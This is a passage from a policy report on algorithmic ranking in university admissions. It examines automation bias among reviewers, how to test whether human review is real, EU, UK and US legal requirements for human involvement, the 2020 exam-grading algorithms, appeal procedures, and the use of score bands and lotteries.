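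The workers may not have realised that any particular score was wrong, but they had heard the call and could look up the county's records, so they could judge the risk themselves. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who join later, and have always had a score, would do as well. An admissions office that introduces a tool this year may have the same advantage at first and lose it as experienced readers leave.

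Other field studies that Lee and colleagues review give mixed results on fairness. At the same hotline, Hao-Fei Cheng and co-authors found that workers' judgement reduced the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 20 percent under the algorithm alone to 9 percent. In Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges overrode recommended defaults to set harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which increased the racial gap in detention.

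Judges in Virginia partly followed risk scores when sentencing, but gave young defendants more lenient sentences than their scores indicated. They also used the scores less over time, and the tool did not bring the expected gains in public safety. In a randomised trial of another risk assessment, showing it to judges had little overall effect on their decisions. Similarly, the choice of score had little effect on admissions officers.

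In one of the studies, advisers at Georgia State University used an algorithm to help decide which students to contact. Researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm did not have. The study concerns support for enrolled students rather than admissions, but it shows university staff adding their own knowledge to a prediction.

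Differences between participants may explain much of the conflict between experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited Mechanical Turk workers, who have no stake in the decisions and an incentive to finish quickly. All four studies that found no automation bias used specialists on tasks that suited their work. Some studies did find bias in specialists on realistic tasks, but the evidence was much weaker. This suggests that experienced admissions officers may be less prone to automation bias than the participants in the résumé experiment. But a teacher with hundreds of files to read by May still has an incentive to hurry, even with relevant expertise.

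### The case against relying on human oversight

Human review is a popular safeguard among both policymakers and the people software assesses. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says it is quickly becoming American policymakers' default answer to the risks of AI in government. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hypothetical hiring systems. Human involvement mattered more to them than an explanation, an appeal, an independent bias audit or the right to opt out.

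Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, argues that this trust is often misplaced. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm. Green cites evidence that people often fail to notice bad recommendations, and that when they do override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Requiring human oversight can therefore do harm, because it makes a flawed tool seem safe enough to adopt. If something goes wrong, the agency can also blame the reviewer instead of defending its choice of tool.

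Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova's experiment, which Lee and colleagues cite, supports the first part of the argument. People monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, where intervention would have helped most. Green also gave the *Financial Times* a practical reason for poor oversight, which is that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as the university's Ford School (2025) reports.

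The Allegheny study shows that poor oversight isn't inevitable. The workers it examined avoided many mistakes by using information the score did not reflect and their experience of deciding without the score. Green's criticism applies more strongly when an institution adds reviewers who lack that information and experience. In French admissions, a board member with two minutes per file can open the school report that the spreadsheet has already scored, but has little time to find anything the formula missed.

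The second part of Green's argument, about responsibility, applies however good the reviewers are. Even an excellent reviewer can't make up for the decision to leave 8,750 files unread. If a university answers criticism of its tool by pointing to its human reviewers, it avoids explaining why it chose that tool and that cut-off.

### How to tell whether review is real

An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If reviewers seldom override a tool, as with the French pre-rankings, they may be deferring to it or the tool may be good. If they often override it, as in Kentucky, they may be correcting it carefully, the tool may be poor, or they may be acting on their own prejudices.

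Two boards with the same override rate can perform very differently. Suppose each reads 1,000 files and the tool is wrong about 50 of them. The first board corrects 40 of the errors and overturns 10 correct decisions. The second corrects 3 errors and overturns 47 correct decisions. Both boards override the tool in 5 percent of files, but the first reduces errors from 50 to 20, while the second increases them to 94. To tell the boards apart, a university has to know how often reviewers override the tool when it is wrong and how often when it is right. The Allegheny study was informative because it made this kind of comparison.

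Admissions rarely has an agreed right answer, so a university would need another standard to compare decisions against, such as the view of several experienced readers who have not seen the score. It would also need to look closely at the cut-off, where small differences matter most. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a person and an AI agent separately marked 20 handwritten university exams. Their total marks had a correlation of 0.97, but the AI gave 0.68 marks more on average. That makes no difference to most students, but it can change the grade of someone just below a boundary. The study did not test whether a person who saw the AI's mark would have followed it.

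Reading times are better evidence that a file wasn't reviewed than that it was. The Purdue coordinator's 12 seconds per applicant rule out a full reading, but a reviewer who had a file open for ten minutes may have been doing something else. How reading times vary with score can be more useful than the average. If reviewers spend twelve minutes on files with high scores and two on files with low ones, the ranking is already affecting how much consideration applicants get, even if every reviewer can open every file.

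A university could test reviewers' attention more directly by giving some files from an earlier year a wrong score and counting how many the reviewers correct. The error should be one that the file reveals, such as a score based on a single mark because another is missing. The unqualified fifth candidate served as a similar check in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Participants chose that candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials (15 percent). The software never recommended the candidate, so these mistakes came from inattention or poor judgement.

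A university can test reviewers by planting errors in past files, which avoids harming current applicants. However, reviewers may take more care if they know about the test, and the result is imprecise unless the university plants many errors. If reviewers catch 24 out of 30 errors, the estimated detection rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

Planted errors test only the files that reviewers open. To check for deserving applicants among the 8,750 it planned to refuse unread, the board in the triage example would have to read a random sample of those files. If 1 percent of those applicants deserved a place, a sample of 300 would contain three of them on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰). Reading the sample at ten minutes per file would take 50 hours. Finding three would show a problem but give only a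 rough estimate of its size, because the true number among the 8,750 could be anywhere from about 20 to about 250. The board should mix the sample in with the 1,000 files it already reads and hide the scores on all of them, because knowing which applicants the tool had ranked low could sway reviewers' judgement.

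## What human involvement does the law require, before or after the decision?

Universities can run such checks whether or not a law requires them. Under data protection law, the question is usually the simpler one of whether a person really took part in the decision. Some laws also let a refused applicant ask for a person to review the decision.

One example shows how the laws differ. A selective programme receives 3,000 applications for 100 places. Its board agrees the coefficients in January, and in April a spreadsheet ranks the applicants. The board then meets for two hours, discusses 40 files with missing marks, and approves the rest of the list unchanged. Members can open any file and move any applicant, but nobody opens the other 2,960 files.

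### Article 22 and token involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's national data protection authorities give university admissions as an example of a sufficiently significant decision in their joint guidelines on Article 22, revised in February 2018. Whether Article 22 applies when a board approves the ranking therefore depends on whether the decision is still based "solely" on automated processing.

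Data protection authorities don't read "solely" literally in Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so the board's approval of the list is not enough on its own to avoid the article. Under their guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and a person who routinely applies an automated result without influencing it doesn't count. Whoever oversees the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

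The board has the authority and probably the competence, but for 2,960 applicants it considered only a score and a rank. On the authorities' reading, the board judged only 40 people itself and left the rest to the spreadsheet. Choosing the coefficients in January doesn't count as considering these applicants' data.

The guidelines don't bind courts, but courts have reasoned similarly. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found it had not shown that their part was more than symbolic. If a court took the same approach to admissions, a university would need evidence of what its board did, and minutes recording that members approved a list would be weak evidence.

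Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is a poor basis for admissions if applicants who refuse will not be considered. The contract exception is more promising. The guidelines give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job, which may need fully automated means to sift out irrelevant ones before drawing up a shortlist. A university could make the same argument about its own number of applications, although the argument would be weaker for 3,000 than for 50,000. It is also not obvious that a place at a public university is based on a contract.

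EU law sometimes accepts human involvement after a decision instead of before it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract to automate a decision must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. French law is stricter for Parcoursup, where the Constitutional Council requires the board to assess applicants' merits before a decision is made.

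Article 22 still has its original wording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to rewrite it as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. An organisation could then have relied on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The member states' first compromise text appeared to drop this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states planned to vote on their position in June but disagreed about its content, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). They agreed on one on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

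### Scores that someone else relies on

If a university buys its scores from a company, the company could say that it only supplies a number, and the university could say that it can't explain a number it didn't calculate. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this problem in a case about credit.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to disclose how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA answered that the lender made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would escape Article 22 of the GDPR because it had not made the final decision,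 and the lender would lack the information to explain the score.

The court did not define "strongly", but it relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. By that measure, the approving board relies heavily on its spreadsheet, since it left at least 2,960 of 3,000 positions (98.7 percent) unchanged. The officers in the American field experiment seem to have relied very little on the score, since the choice of score had little detectable effect on their decisions.

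Most admissions offices differ from the credit case. The French board, for example, runs its own spreadsheet, so no second organisation is involved and the university can't claim not to know the formula. The ruling fits a tool from an outside supplier better, though even then a lawyer could dispute whether admission counts as a contract. For an in-house tool, the ruling is mainly useful because the court looked at what determined the decision in practice rather than who signed it.

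A second ruling concerns what people can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not, because most people couldn't understand it. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

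In admissions, an explanation of this kind is short. Suppose applicant A took the last place with a score of 14.4 and applicant B missed it with 14.2. The university could tell B that a mathematics mark of 13.4 instead of 13 would have reversed the order, since 0.6 × 13.4 + 0.4 × 16 = 14.44. This would tell B more than a letter saying that an algorithm had assisted the board. B might also notice that the French teacher's comments had not counted towards the score.

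But this right to an explanation applies to decisions that fall under Article 22. A university that persuades a court that its board was meaningfully involved may therefore owe B a less detailed account of the formula, even if the formula determined most of the ranking.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and puts duties on those who build and use such systems. These uses include determining access or admission to education at any level. According to the preamble, they are included because such systems can shape the course of a person's education and working life, and so their ability to earn a living, and because badly designed ones can repeat historical discrimination.

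The approving board may fall outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system by its capacity to infer how to produce an output, and the preamble excludes software that only executes rules defined by people. A spreadsheet that applies coefficients entered by teachers seems to be excluded. A model trained on past decisions, or a language model that scores essays, meets the definition. A French programme could therefore use a formula, leave 2,960 files unread and have none of the Act's duties, but it would have all of them if it used a trained model, even if it read every file. The GDPR does not distinguish between formulas and trained models in this way.

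If the board does switch to a trained model, its supplier might say that the model only does preparatory work for the board's decision. The Act has an exception for systems that don't materially influence a decision, including those that carry out a narrow procedural task or a task preparatory to an assessment. The preamble's examples of preparatory work include indexing, searching and translating documents. Software that only copies marks from a transcript into a database, as Georgia Tech's does, would probably qualify for the exception if a European university used it.

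A ranking tool would not qualify for the exception, which never covers a system that profiles people. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance or behaviour, and ranking applicants seems to require this. Essay summaries like those Stony Brook is testing are less clear-cut. A tool that only shortens an essay does preparatory work, but one that flags a bereavement as something the officer should weigh starts to assess the applicant. A supplier that claims the exception must document its reasons before selling the system.

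Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the university must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

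Most of these are things a person must be *able* to do. If the approving board's members had training, knew about automation bias and could move any applicant, the university could reasonably argue that it complied, even though nobody opened 2,960 files. A regulator might answer that two hours for 3,000 applicants is too little "support", but the Act sets no minimum reading time. Article 14 provides for human control over the system, and the Act leaves any duty to consider each applicant to other laws.

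Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person adversely affected by a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR may not give applicants this right. Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so a university still has this duty when its admissions board makes the final decision.

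The EU AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to admissions systems from 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law adopted on 8 July that year and in force from 27 July postponed them, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the compromise text attributed the postponement to delays in producing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities. On the Parcoursup calendar, the first boards to rank applicants after the new date will do so in spring 2028. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in service into compliance, unless a significant design change brought the duty forward.

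### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

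The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the phrase on 31 March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, gives a non-exhaustive list of five things that the person involved should do or have for every decision about an individual. The table applies the list to the approving board.

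| What the ICO expects of the person | The 40 discussed files | The other 2,960 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Yes | No |
| Can influence the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Has discretion and authority to change the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Is trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Probably, since members set the coefficients | Probably |
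| Takes account of the relevant data and factors | Yes, if members read more than the missing mark | No |

The board has all the power it needs over the 2,960 applicants, but its involvement falls short because it does not read their applications. According to the ICO, designing or building the system does not count as human involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a person. Entering the data does not count either. Spot checks are insufficient because the cases nobody checks have no human involvement. The involvement must come before the university applies the decision to the applicant, while the reviewer can still change it.

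A board could find one better argument in the same guidance, because the ICO doesn't treat every automated output as a decision by the system. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, software that rejects the others is only applying the shop's rule. A university with a published minimum grade could say the same of software that rejects applicants below it. By contrast, the ICO treats software that evaluates would-be tenants' rental history and behaviour as making decisions itself. A weighted ranking is somewhere between the two. The teachers fixed the rule, but it didn't specify that a score of 14.2 would miss a place. That depended on how the software compared 3,000 people, so the ranking looks more like the lettings example.

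Binns and Veale ask whose outcome is significant. Under the guidance, the practical answer is to apply the safeguards to everyone unless the organisation can confidently tell which people it affects significantly. A board that has read none of the 2,960 files can't know which of those applicants would have benefited from a reading.

Recruitment is the nearest parallel so far. According to the law firm Wiggin, the ICO found that some employers wrongly believed their tools only supported decisions when the tools were making them. It also told employers to involve people consistently for all candidates at a given stage. This is demanding for triage, because if staff read only the thousand files around a cut-off, the refusals further down are still automated.

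Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than under Article 22. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says employers can either build in real human involvement or let software decide and apply four safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. On this reading, a British university could lawfully use a formula to reject applicants whose files nobody had opened, provided that it told them and dealt properly with their challenges.

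Essays complicate this because applicants often write about an illness or their religious upbringing. The law still restricts fully automated decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or religion. The applicant must explicitly consent to the processing behind the whole decision, or the decision must serve a substantial public interest and be either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. A university would therefore find it harder to stay within the law if it let a language model score such essays and refuse people on the result, with no real human involvement, than if it ranked applicants by their marks.

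The details could still change. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations defining what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The guidance was a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Courts will have to take that code into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's work on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

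### Discrimination law in the United States

American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. No federal rule requires a university to have a person read an application, so the board would not break any such rule merely by approving its list.

Federal law forbids discrimination, whether by a person or a program. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in institutions that receive federal money, and other statutes cover sex and disability. If an American medical school took points off for foreign surnames, as the St George's program did, having a person approve the list would not be a defence.

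A model's use of school or surname as a proxy for race is harder to challenge. The American counterpart of indirect discrimination is disparate impact. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that private individuals can't sue under Title VI on that ground alone, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to move away from disparate-impact enforcement, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. A refused applicant who suspects a model of using a proxy would normally have to prove intent, which is difficult when the model learned the pattern from old decisions.

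Applicants may not learn that they were scored. The federal law on education records lets students see their files, but rejected applicants who never enrolled aren't students under that law.

Colorado tried to go further with its 2024 AI law, which covered decisions on enrolment in education, among other things. It would have given people a statement of reasons after an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, but in May, before it took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. The new law keeps notice, an explanation of adverse results, and human review where this is commercially reasonable. That review comes after the decision, so Colorado's approving board could carry on as before and wait for complaints.

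### The grades of 2020

Two episodes during the pandemic showed how people react when an algorithm makes a decision about their education and humans review it afterwards. Neither algorithm ranked university applicants, but British universities make most offers conditional on exam grades, so a pupil whose grade was lowered could lose a place that an admissions board had already offered.

England cancelled its A-levels, the main examinations for university entry, in March 2020. The examinations regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to submit the grade they thought each pupil would have got in each subject, and to rank the pupils in that subject from strongest to weakest. Ofqual considered teachers better at ranking pupils than at predicting grades, so for larger groups its model used the rankings but not the predicted grades.

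The model first worked out how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject. In simplified notation, the share of pupils getting a given grade was

P = C + r × (N − O)

where C is the share who got that grade at the school in recent years, N is the share predicted for this year's pupils from their earlier examination results, O is the same prediction for the school's earlier pupils, and r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results were on record. Suppose that 10 percent of a school's mathematics pupils used to get the top grade, that the predictions were 17 percent for this year and 12 percent for previous years, and that r is 0.8. The school's share rises to 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 percent. In a class of 20 that is about three top grades, which go to the three pupils at the top of the teacher's list. Ofqual then adjusted the grade boundaries so that national results stayed close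 to those of earlier years.

A pupil ranked fourth in that class could not get the top grade, however good they were. No teacher had decided that, and nobody reviewed the case before the results came out. Very small groups kept their teachers' grades because the statistics were too unreliable for groups of that size. This helped private schools, where such groups are more common. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

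On 13 August Ofqual reported that the process had lowered 39.1 percent of teachers' grades in England: 35.6 percent by one grade, 3.3 percent by two and 0.2 percent by three. It had raised 2.2 percent. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual agreed to give pupils their teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

Ofqual had maintained that no automated decision-making took place, because teachers and examination board staff were involved. Teachers had judged every pupil individually, far more than the approving board did, but they ranked pupils within a class and the model turned those rankings into grades. Under the ICO's 2026 draft guidance, a system's decision is still subject to the rules if people only supply the data it processes. Had that guidance applied in 2020, Ofqual would probably have needed to show that someone reviewed each grade before release.

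Restoring human judgement also had drawbacks. About 38 percent of grades were now A or above, compared with about 25 percent in 2019. Some teachers had graded more generously than others, and nothing now corrected for the difference. The model had treated individuals arbitrarily to keep grades consistent between schools, and dropping it lost much of that consistency.

The appeals planned for August did little to help. A school could appeal if the model had used the wrong data, but a pupil had no direct right to contest the teacher's ranking or the grade. Two days before the results, the government promised that pupils could rely on their marks in mock examinations. Ofqual published the rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. By then universities had been filling places for two days. UCAS estimated that about 15,000 pupils rejected by their first choice now met its conditions.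 The government lifted the limits it had set on student numbers to make room for them, but a board with 100 laboratory places could not add places in this way.

The organisation behind the International Baccalaureate, a school diploma taken in many countries, also replaced its 2020 examinations with a calculation based on pupils' coursework, teachers' predictions and each school's past results. In August 2020 Norway's data protection authority gave notice that it intended to order the organisation to correct the grades. The authority considered that a grade should reflect the pupil's own work, so using other people's results at the same school made it unfair and inaccurate.

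This was an advance notice, not a final order, but it rested on fairness and accuracy, which are general duties under the GDPR and apply however many people took part in a decision. An admissions formula that gave points for a school's past record could be open to the same objection even if a committee read every file. The approving board's formula is less open to it because it uses the applicant's own marks, though its weakness is the information it leaves out.

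### Can an appeal supply the missing judgement?

Human review after the decision can make up for the lack of it beforehand, but only for applicants who appeal. A reviewer with the full file, enough time and the power to admit would give them the consideration that the board did not.

Suppose that the approving board refused about 2,900 applicants without reading their files, and that a full reading would have given 30 of them a place. If one in ten appeals, and the 30 are no more likely than the others to do so, the university reads 290 files and finds three of the 30. At ten minutes per file, this takes 48 hours. To find all 30, the university would need all 2,900 to appeal, and would then spend 483 hours on the reading it had skipped. Good explanations might help more of the 30 to appeal. But families who know the system, or can pay someone who does, are also more likely to appeal.

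A reviewer who knows that the applicant ranked 1,800th is as exposed to anchoring as the board was, and would also have to overturn a colleague's decision. The applicant may also have no independent body to appeal to. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which covers England and Wales, takes complaints only from students and former students, which excludes people who were refused admission.

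For nine years, France has run a large-scale remedy for master's admissions that applies after the decision. The law of December 2016 let universities select their master's students and, in exchange, gave graduates a right to continue their studies. Recent graduates with a *licence*, the French bachelor's degree, can ask the regional rector for help if they have no offer and are on no waiting list. Roussel and colleagues describe the procedure as on the verge of implosion.

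| Year | Requests to rectors | Admissible |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4,069 | 2,094 |
| 2018 | 4,942 | 2,784 |
| 2019 | 5,322 | 2,887 |
| 2020 | 12,042 | 7,201 |
| 2021 | 11,612 | 6,434 |
| 2022 | 7,663 | 4,281 |
| 2023 | 8,919 | 4,805 |
| 2024 | 6,430 | 3,336 |
| 2025 | 9,180 | 5,298 |

The number of new graduates rose by only 8 percent between 2017 and 2024, which explains little of the growth. The committee thinks applications grew because more students know about the procedure, particularly since the national platform for master's applications opened in 2023.

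The rector's staff first check that the student qualifies. Among other things, the student must have made at least five applications, to at least two different master's degrees and two universities. The staff then look for vacancies and write to universities. The rector is supposed to present at least three offers, but each needs the agreement of the head of the university concerned. In December 2024 the administrative court of appeal in Paris confirmed that the rector must try to obtain these offers but does not have to succeed.

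In 2025 the 5,298 admissible cases produced 97,832 requests to universities, more than 18 for each student. If teachers spent ten minutes on each request, they would need about 16,300 hours, and many of the requests arrive in the middle of the summer. By 31 October the rectors had closed 14 percent of the cases, or about 740, which is one for roughly every 130 requests. The closed cases include students who received three offers and accepted none, so the figure overstates success.

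These figures overstate how much work an ordinary appeal would take, because the rector sends one student's file to many universities. They are also little evidence of whether the original refusals were right, because the rector asks only whether another university has room, not whether the first one misjudged the applicant. By definition, every university these students applied to has refused them, and the committee regards their files as the weakest academically. An appeal limited to applicants near a cut-off might succeed much more often.

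But two of the French problems would affect almost any appeal. The first is timing. Many students who get a place start after teaching has begun, and some don't come because the course is too far away. The committee wants joint panels of university and rectorate staff to decide cases between about 20 August and 5 September, so that students can start with everyone else. Some of those it consulted would rather abolish the procedure, except for disabled and seriously ill students.

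The second is authority. The rector can assign places directly to disabled and seriously ill students, without a university's consent. In the Paris region, the rector assigned places to 62 such students in 2025, but the universities did not enrol 17 of them.

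## Which admissions designs leave room for human judgement?

An appeal helps only the applicants who make one. A university that wants people to judge applicants before the decision can give readers fewer files or more time, stop asking them to make distinctions that the files don't support, keep their opinions separate from the software's output, and let outsiders check the result.

The demands of these designs are easiest to compare for one board. In the earlier triage example, 10,000 people apply for 500 places and the board has time to read 1,000 files at ten minutes each. Each row of the table changes one thing in that example. We assume that four programmes have the same applicants and the same reading time in the sharing row, and that one file in five goes to a second reader in the row on hidden scores.

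| Change | Reading hours | Applicants nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 167 | 9,000 |
| Half as many applications | 167 | 4,000 |
| Four programmes share their reading | 667 in total | 6,000 |
| Twice as much reading time | 333 | 8,000 |
| Readers score files before seeing the software's score | 200 | 9,000 |
| An extra random sample of 300 refused files | 217 | 8,700 |
| A lottery for every place | 0 | 10,000 |

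Reading everyone would take 1,667 hours, and no single change comes close to making that affordable.

### Fewer files or more time

Parcoursup applicants can make up to ten choices, plus twenty sub-choices within grouped applications. Some people who spoke to the deputies Courbon and Gumbs wanted to raise or abolish the limit. The deputies rejected this because boards already struggle to examine the files in time. But the deputies also propose a minimum of five choices, which would add some applications.

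Limiting Parcoursup applicants to five choices each, as UCAS does, would cut the 14 million choices of 2026 to 5.2 million at most. Applications to the most crowded programmes would fall less sharply, because applicants would drop their fallback choices before the law degree they most wanted. They would also have to guess their chances earlier. Parcoursup doesn't ask applicants to rank their choices at the start, so that nobody gives up an ambitious course for fear of wasting a high rank. A tight limit would bring some of that fear back.

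A little evidence on application limits comes from the Netherlands, where applicants could apply to only one programme with capped places until 2016 and to two from 2017. Meeuwsen, Kurysheva and colleagues (2025), in *Student Selection*, report that a biomedical degree at Utrecht University had 762 applicants in 2013–2015 and 1,370 in 2016–2018. But the degree also replaced its lottery with selection in 2016, so the new limit may explain only part of the rise.

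Shared selection saves time because one reading can serve several programmes. Fourteen French management schools already recruit through a single competition, and a 2023 ministerial order imposed one on the four public veterinary schools. The 21 public architecture schools each run their own selection, with tests across the country between late April and mid-May, so no applicant can attend them all. Courbon and Gumbs want public institutions to group together, mainly so that applicants can try for more schools.

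When four programmes share one review of each applicant, a single careless reader can lead all four to reject someone. Programmes could use part of the saving for a second, independent reading. They would also have to agree on what to look for, which is harder for architecture schools with different specialities. One compromise would be to share the readers' ratings and let each school apply its own weights.

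More time helps only if someone is available to read the applications. Ten full-time readers would need about nine weeks for the Paris 1 law applications, and boards had less than six in 2026. Finishing later would keep applicants waiting, whereas the platform has cut its main admission phase from 108 days in 2018 to 40 in 2026. Starting earlier would give boards less information in each application. Grosperrin (2023) notes in *Rapport d'information sur la procédure Parcoursup* that French pupils sat their specialist exams in March in 2023 and boards could see the marks. Catherine Moisan, then a member of Parcoursup's ethics committee, told News Tank's *Parcoursup* (2024) that the March exams had led to absenteeism, and the exams are now in June.

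Universities can also stop asking for documents that nobody will read. In 2025 a French pupil sent a cookie recipe instead of a motivation letter, to show that boards didn't look at the whole file. Courbon and Gumbs propose dropping the letter unless a programme asks for it and explains how it will use it. One engineering school triages the letters with a keyword search and reads closely only those that the search picks out.

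The University of Groningen's *Framework for admission to fixed quota degree programmes* (2023) allows programmes to require a motivation letter as a sign of effort, but not to count it towards an applicant's rank, because letters predict performance poorly and favour people with help from parents, coaches or AI. The framework draws on a Dutch professional handbook on selection. The handbook's test of whether a procedure yields enough information to justify the work it makes for applicants and staff is also a good test for a ranking tool.

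### Score bands and lotteries

Rankings often separate applicants more finely than the evidence allows. Suppose applicant A scores 14.4 and applicant B scores 14.2, and each score has an independent standard error of half a point. The difference between the scores then has a standard error of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71, and the chance that A is the stronger applicant is only about 61 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

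A score band treats applicants whose scores fall within it as equal, so the admissions board needs another way to choose among them. Of the countries covered in this report, the Netherlands has the most experience of using a lottery to do this.

Dutch universities used lotteries for oversubscribed programmes from 1975 to 2016. For much of that time, better school grades improved an applicant's odds. On the Utrecht biomedical degree, applicants with an average of at least 8 out of 10 got in automatically, and the rest entered a draw in four bands with odds in the ratio 9:6:4:3. If each band had 100 people and there were 110 places, their chances would be 45, 30, 20 and 15 percent. An applicant just below the top band would have a 30 percent chance instead of 45, whereas under a strict cut-off at the same point they would have none.

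Many people thought lotteries were unfair because a motivated applicant could lose to a luckier one. From 2000, programmes could select up to half of their students, and from 2017 they had to select all of them, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?*. Then evidence grew that selection favoured some families, and a law in force since September 2023 allows lotteries again. The education minister counted 26 programmes that would use one in 2025–26, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Minister wants institutions to better explain selection procedures*. By 2026, three of the eight medical programmes used only a lottery, and Utrecht filled 238 of its 297 medical places by lottery.

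Mulder, Wouters and colleagues (2022), in *Selection for health professions education leads to increased inequality of opportunity*, followed three cohorts of Dutch 16-year-olds as universities moved from combining a lottery with selection to using selection alone. Women and applicants from the wealthiest tenth of families already had better odds of admission under the combined system. Under full selection, applicants with a parent in a health profession also had an advantage, and applicants with a migration background had lower odds. *Investigating the support for equitable admissions policies in health professions education* reports an odds ratio of 1.27 for having a health-professional parent. If an applicant without such a parent had a 30 percent chance of admission, a comparable applicant with one would have about 35 percent.

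A lottery can't correct inequalities that arise before anyone applies. Women and people with rich parents are overrepresented among Dutch health students whether admission is by lottery or selection.

The old mixed system also allowed a rare test of selection. Applicants rejected by a medical school in Amsterdam went into the weighted lottery, and some won a place there. *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students* (Vos, Wouters and colleagues, 2019) compared these lottery entrants with the students the school had selected between 2006 and 2009. The school first scored activities and motivation, then set academic tests.

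| How students got in | Number | Degree in three years (%) | Degree in four years (%) | Dropped out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 416 | 64.2 | 81.5 | 7.5 |
| Lottery, after rejection on activities and motivation | 169 | 57.4 | 80.5 | 8.3 |
| Lottery, after rejection on the tests | 57 | 50.9 | 78.9 | 3.5 |
| Lottery, after withdrawing from selection | 42 | 42.9 | 71.4 | 16.7 |
| Lottery only | 366 | 51.6 | 74.3 | 9.3 |

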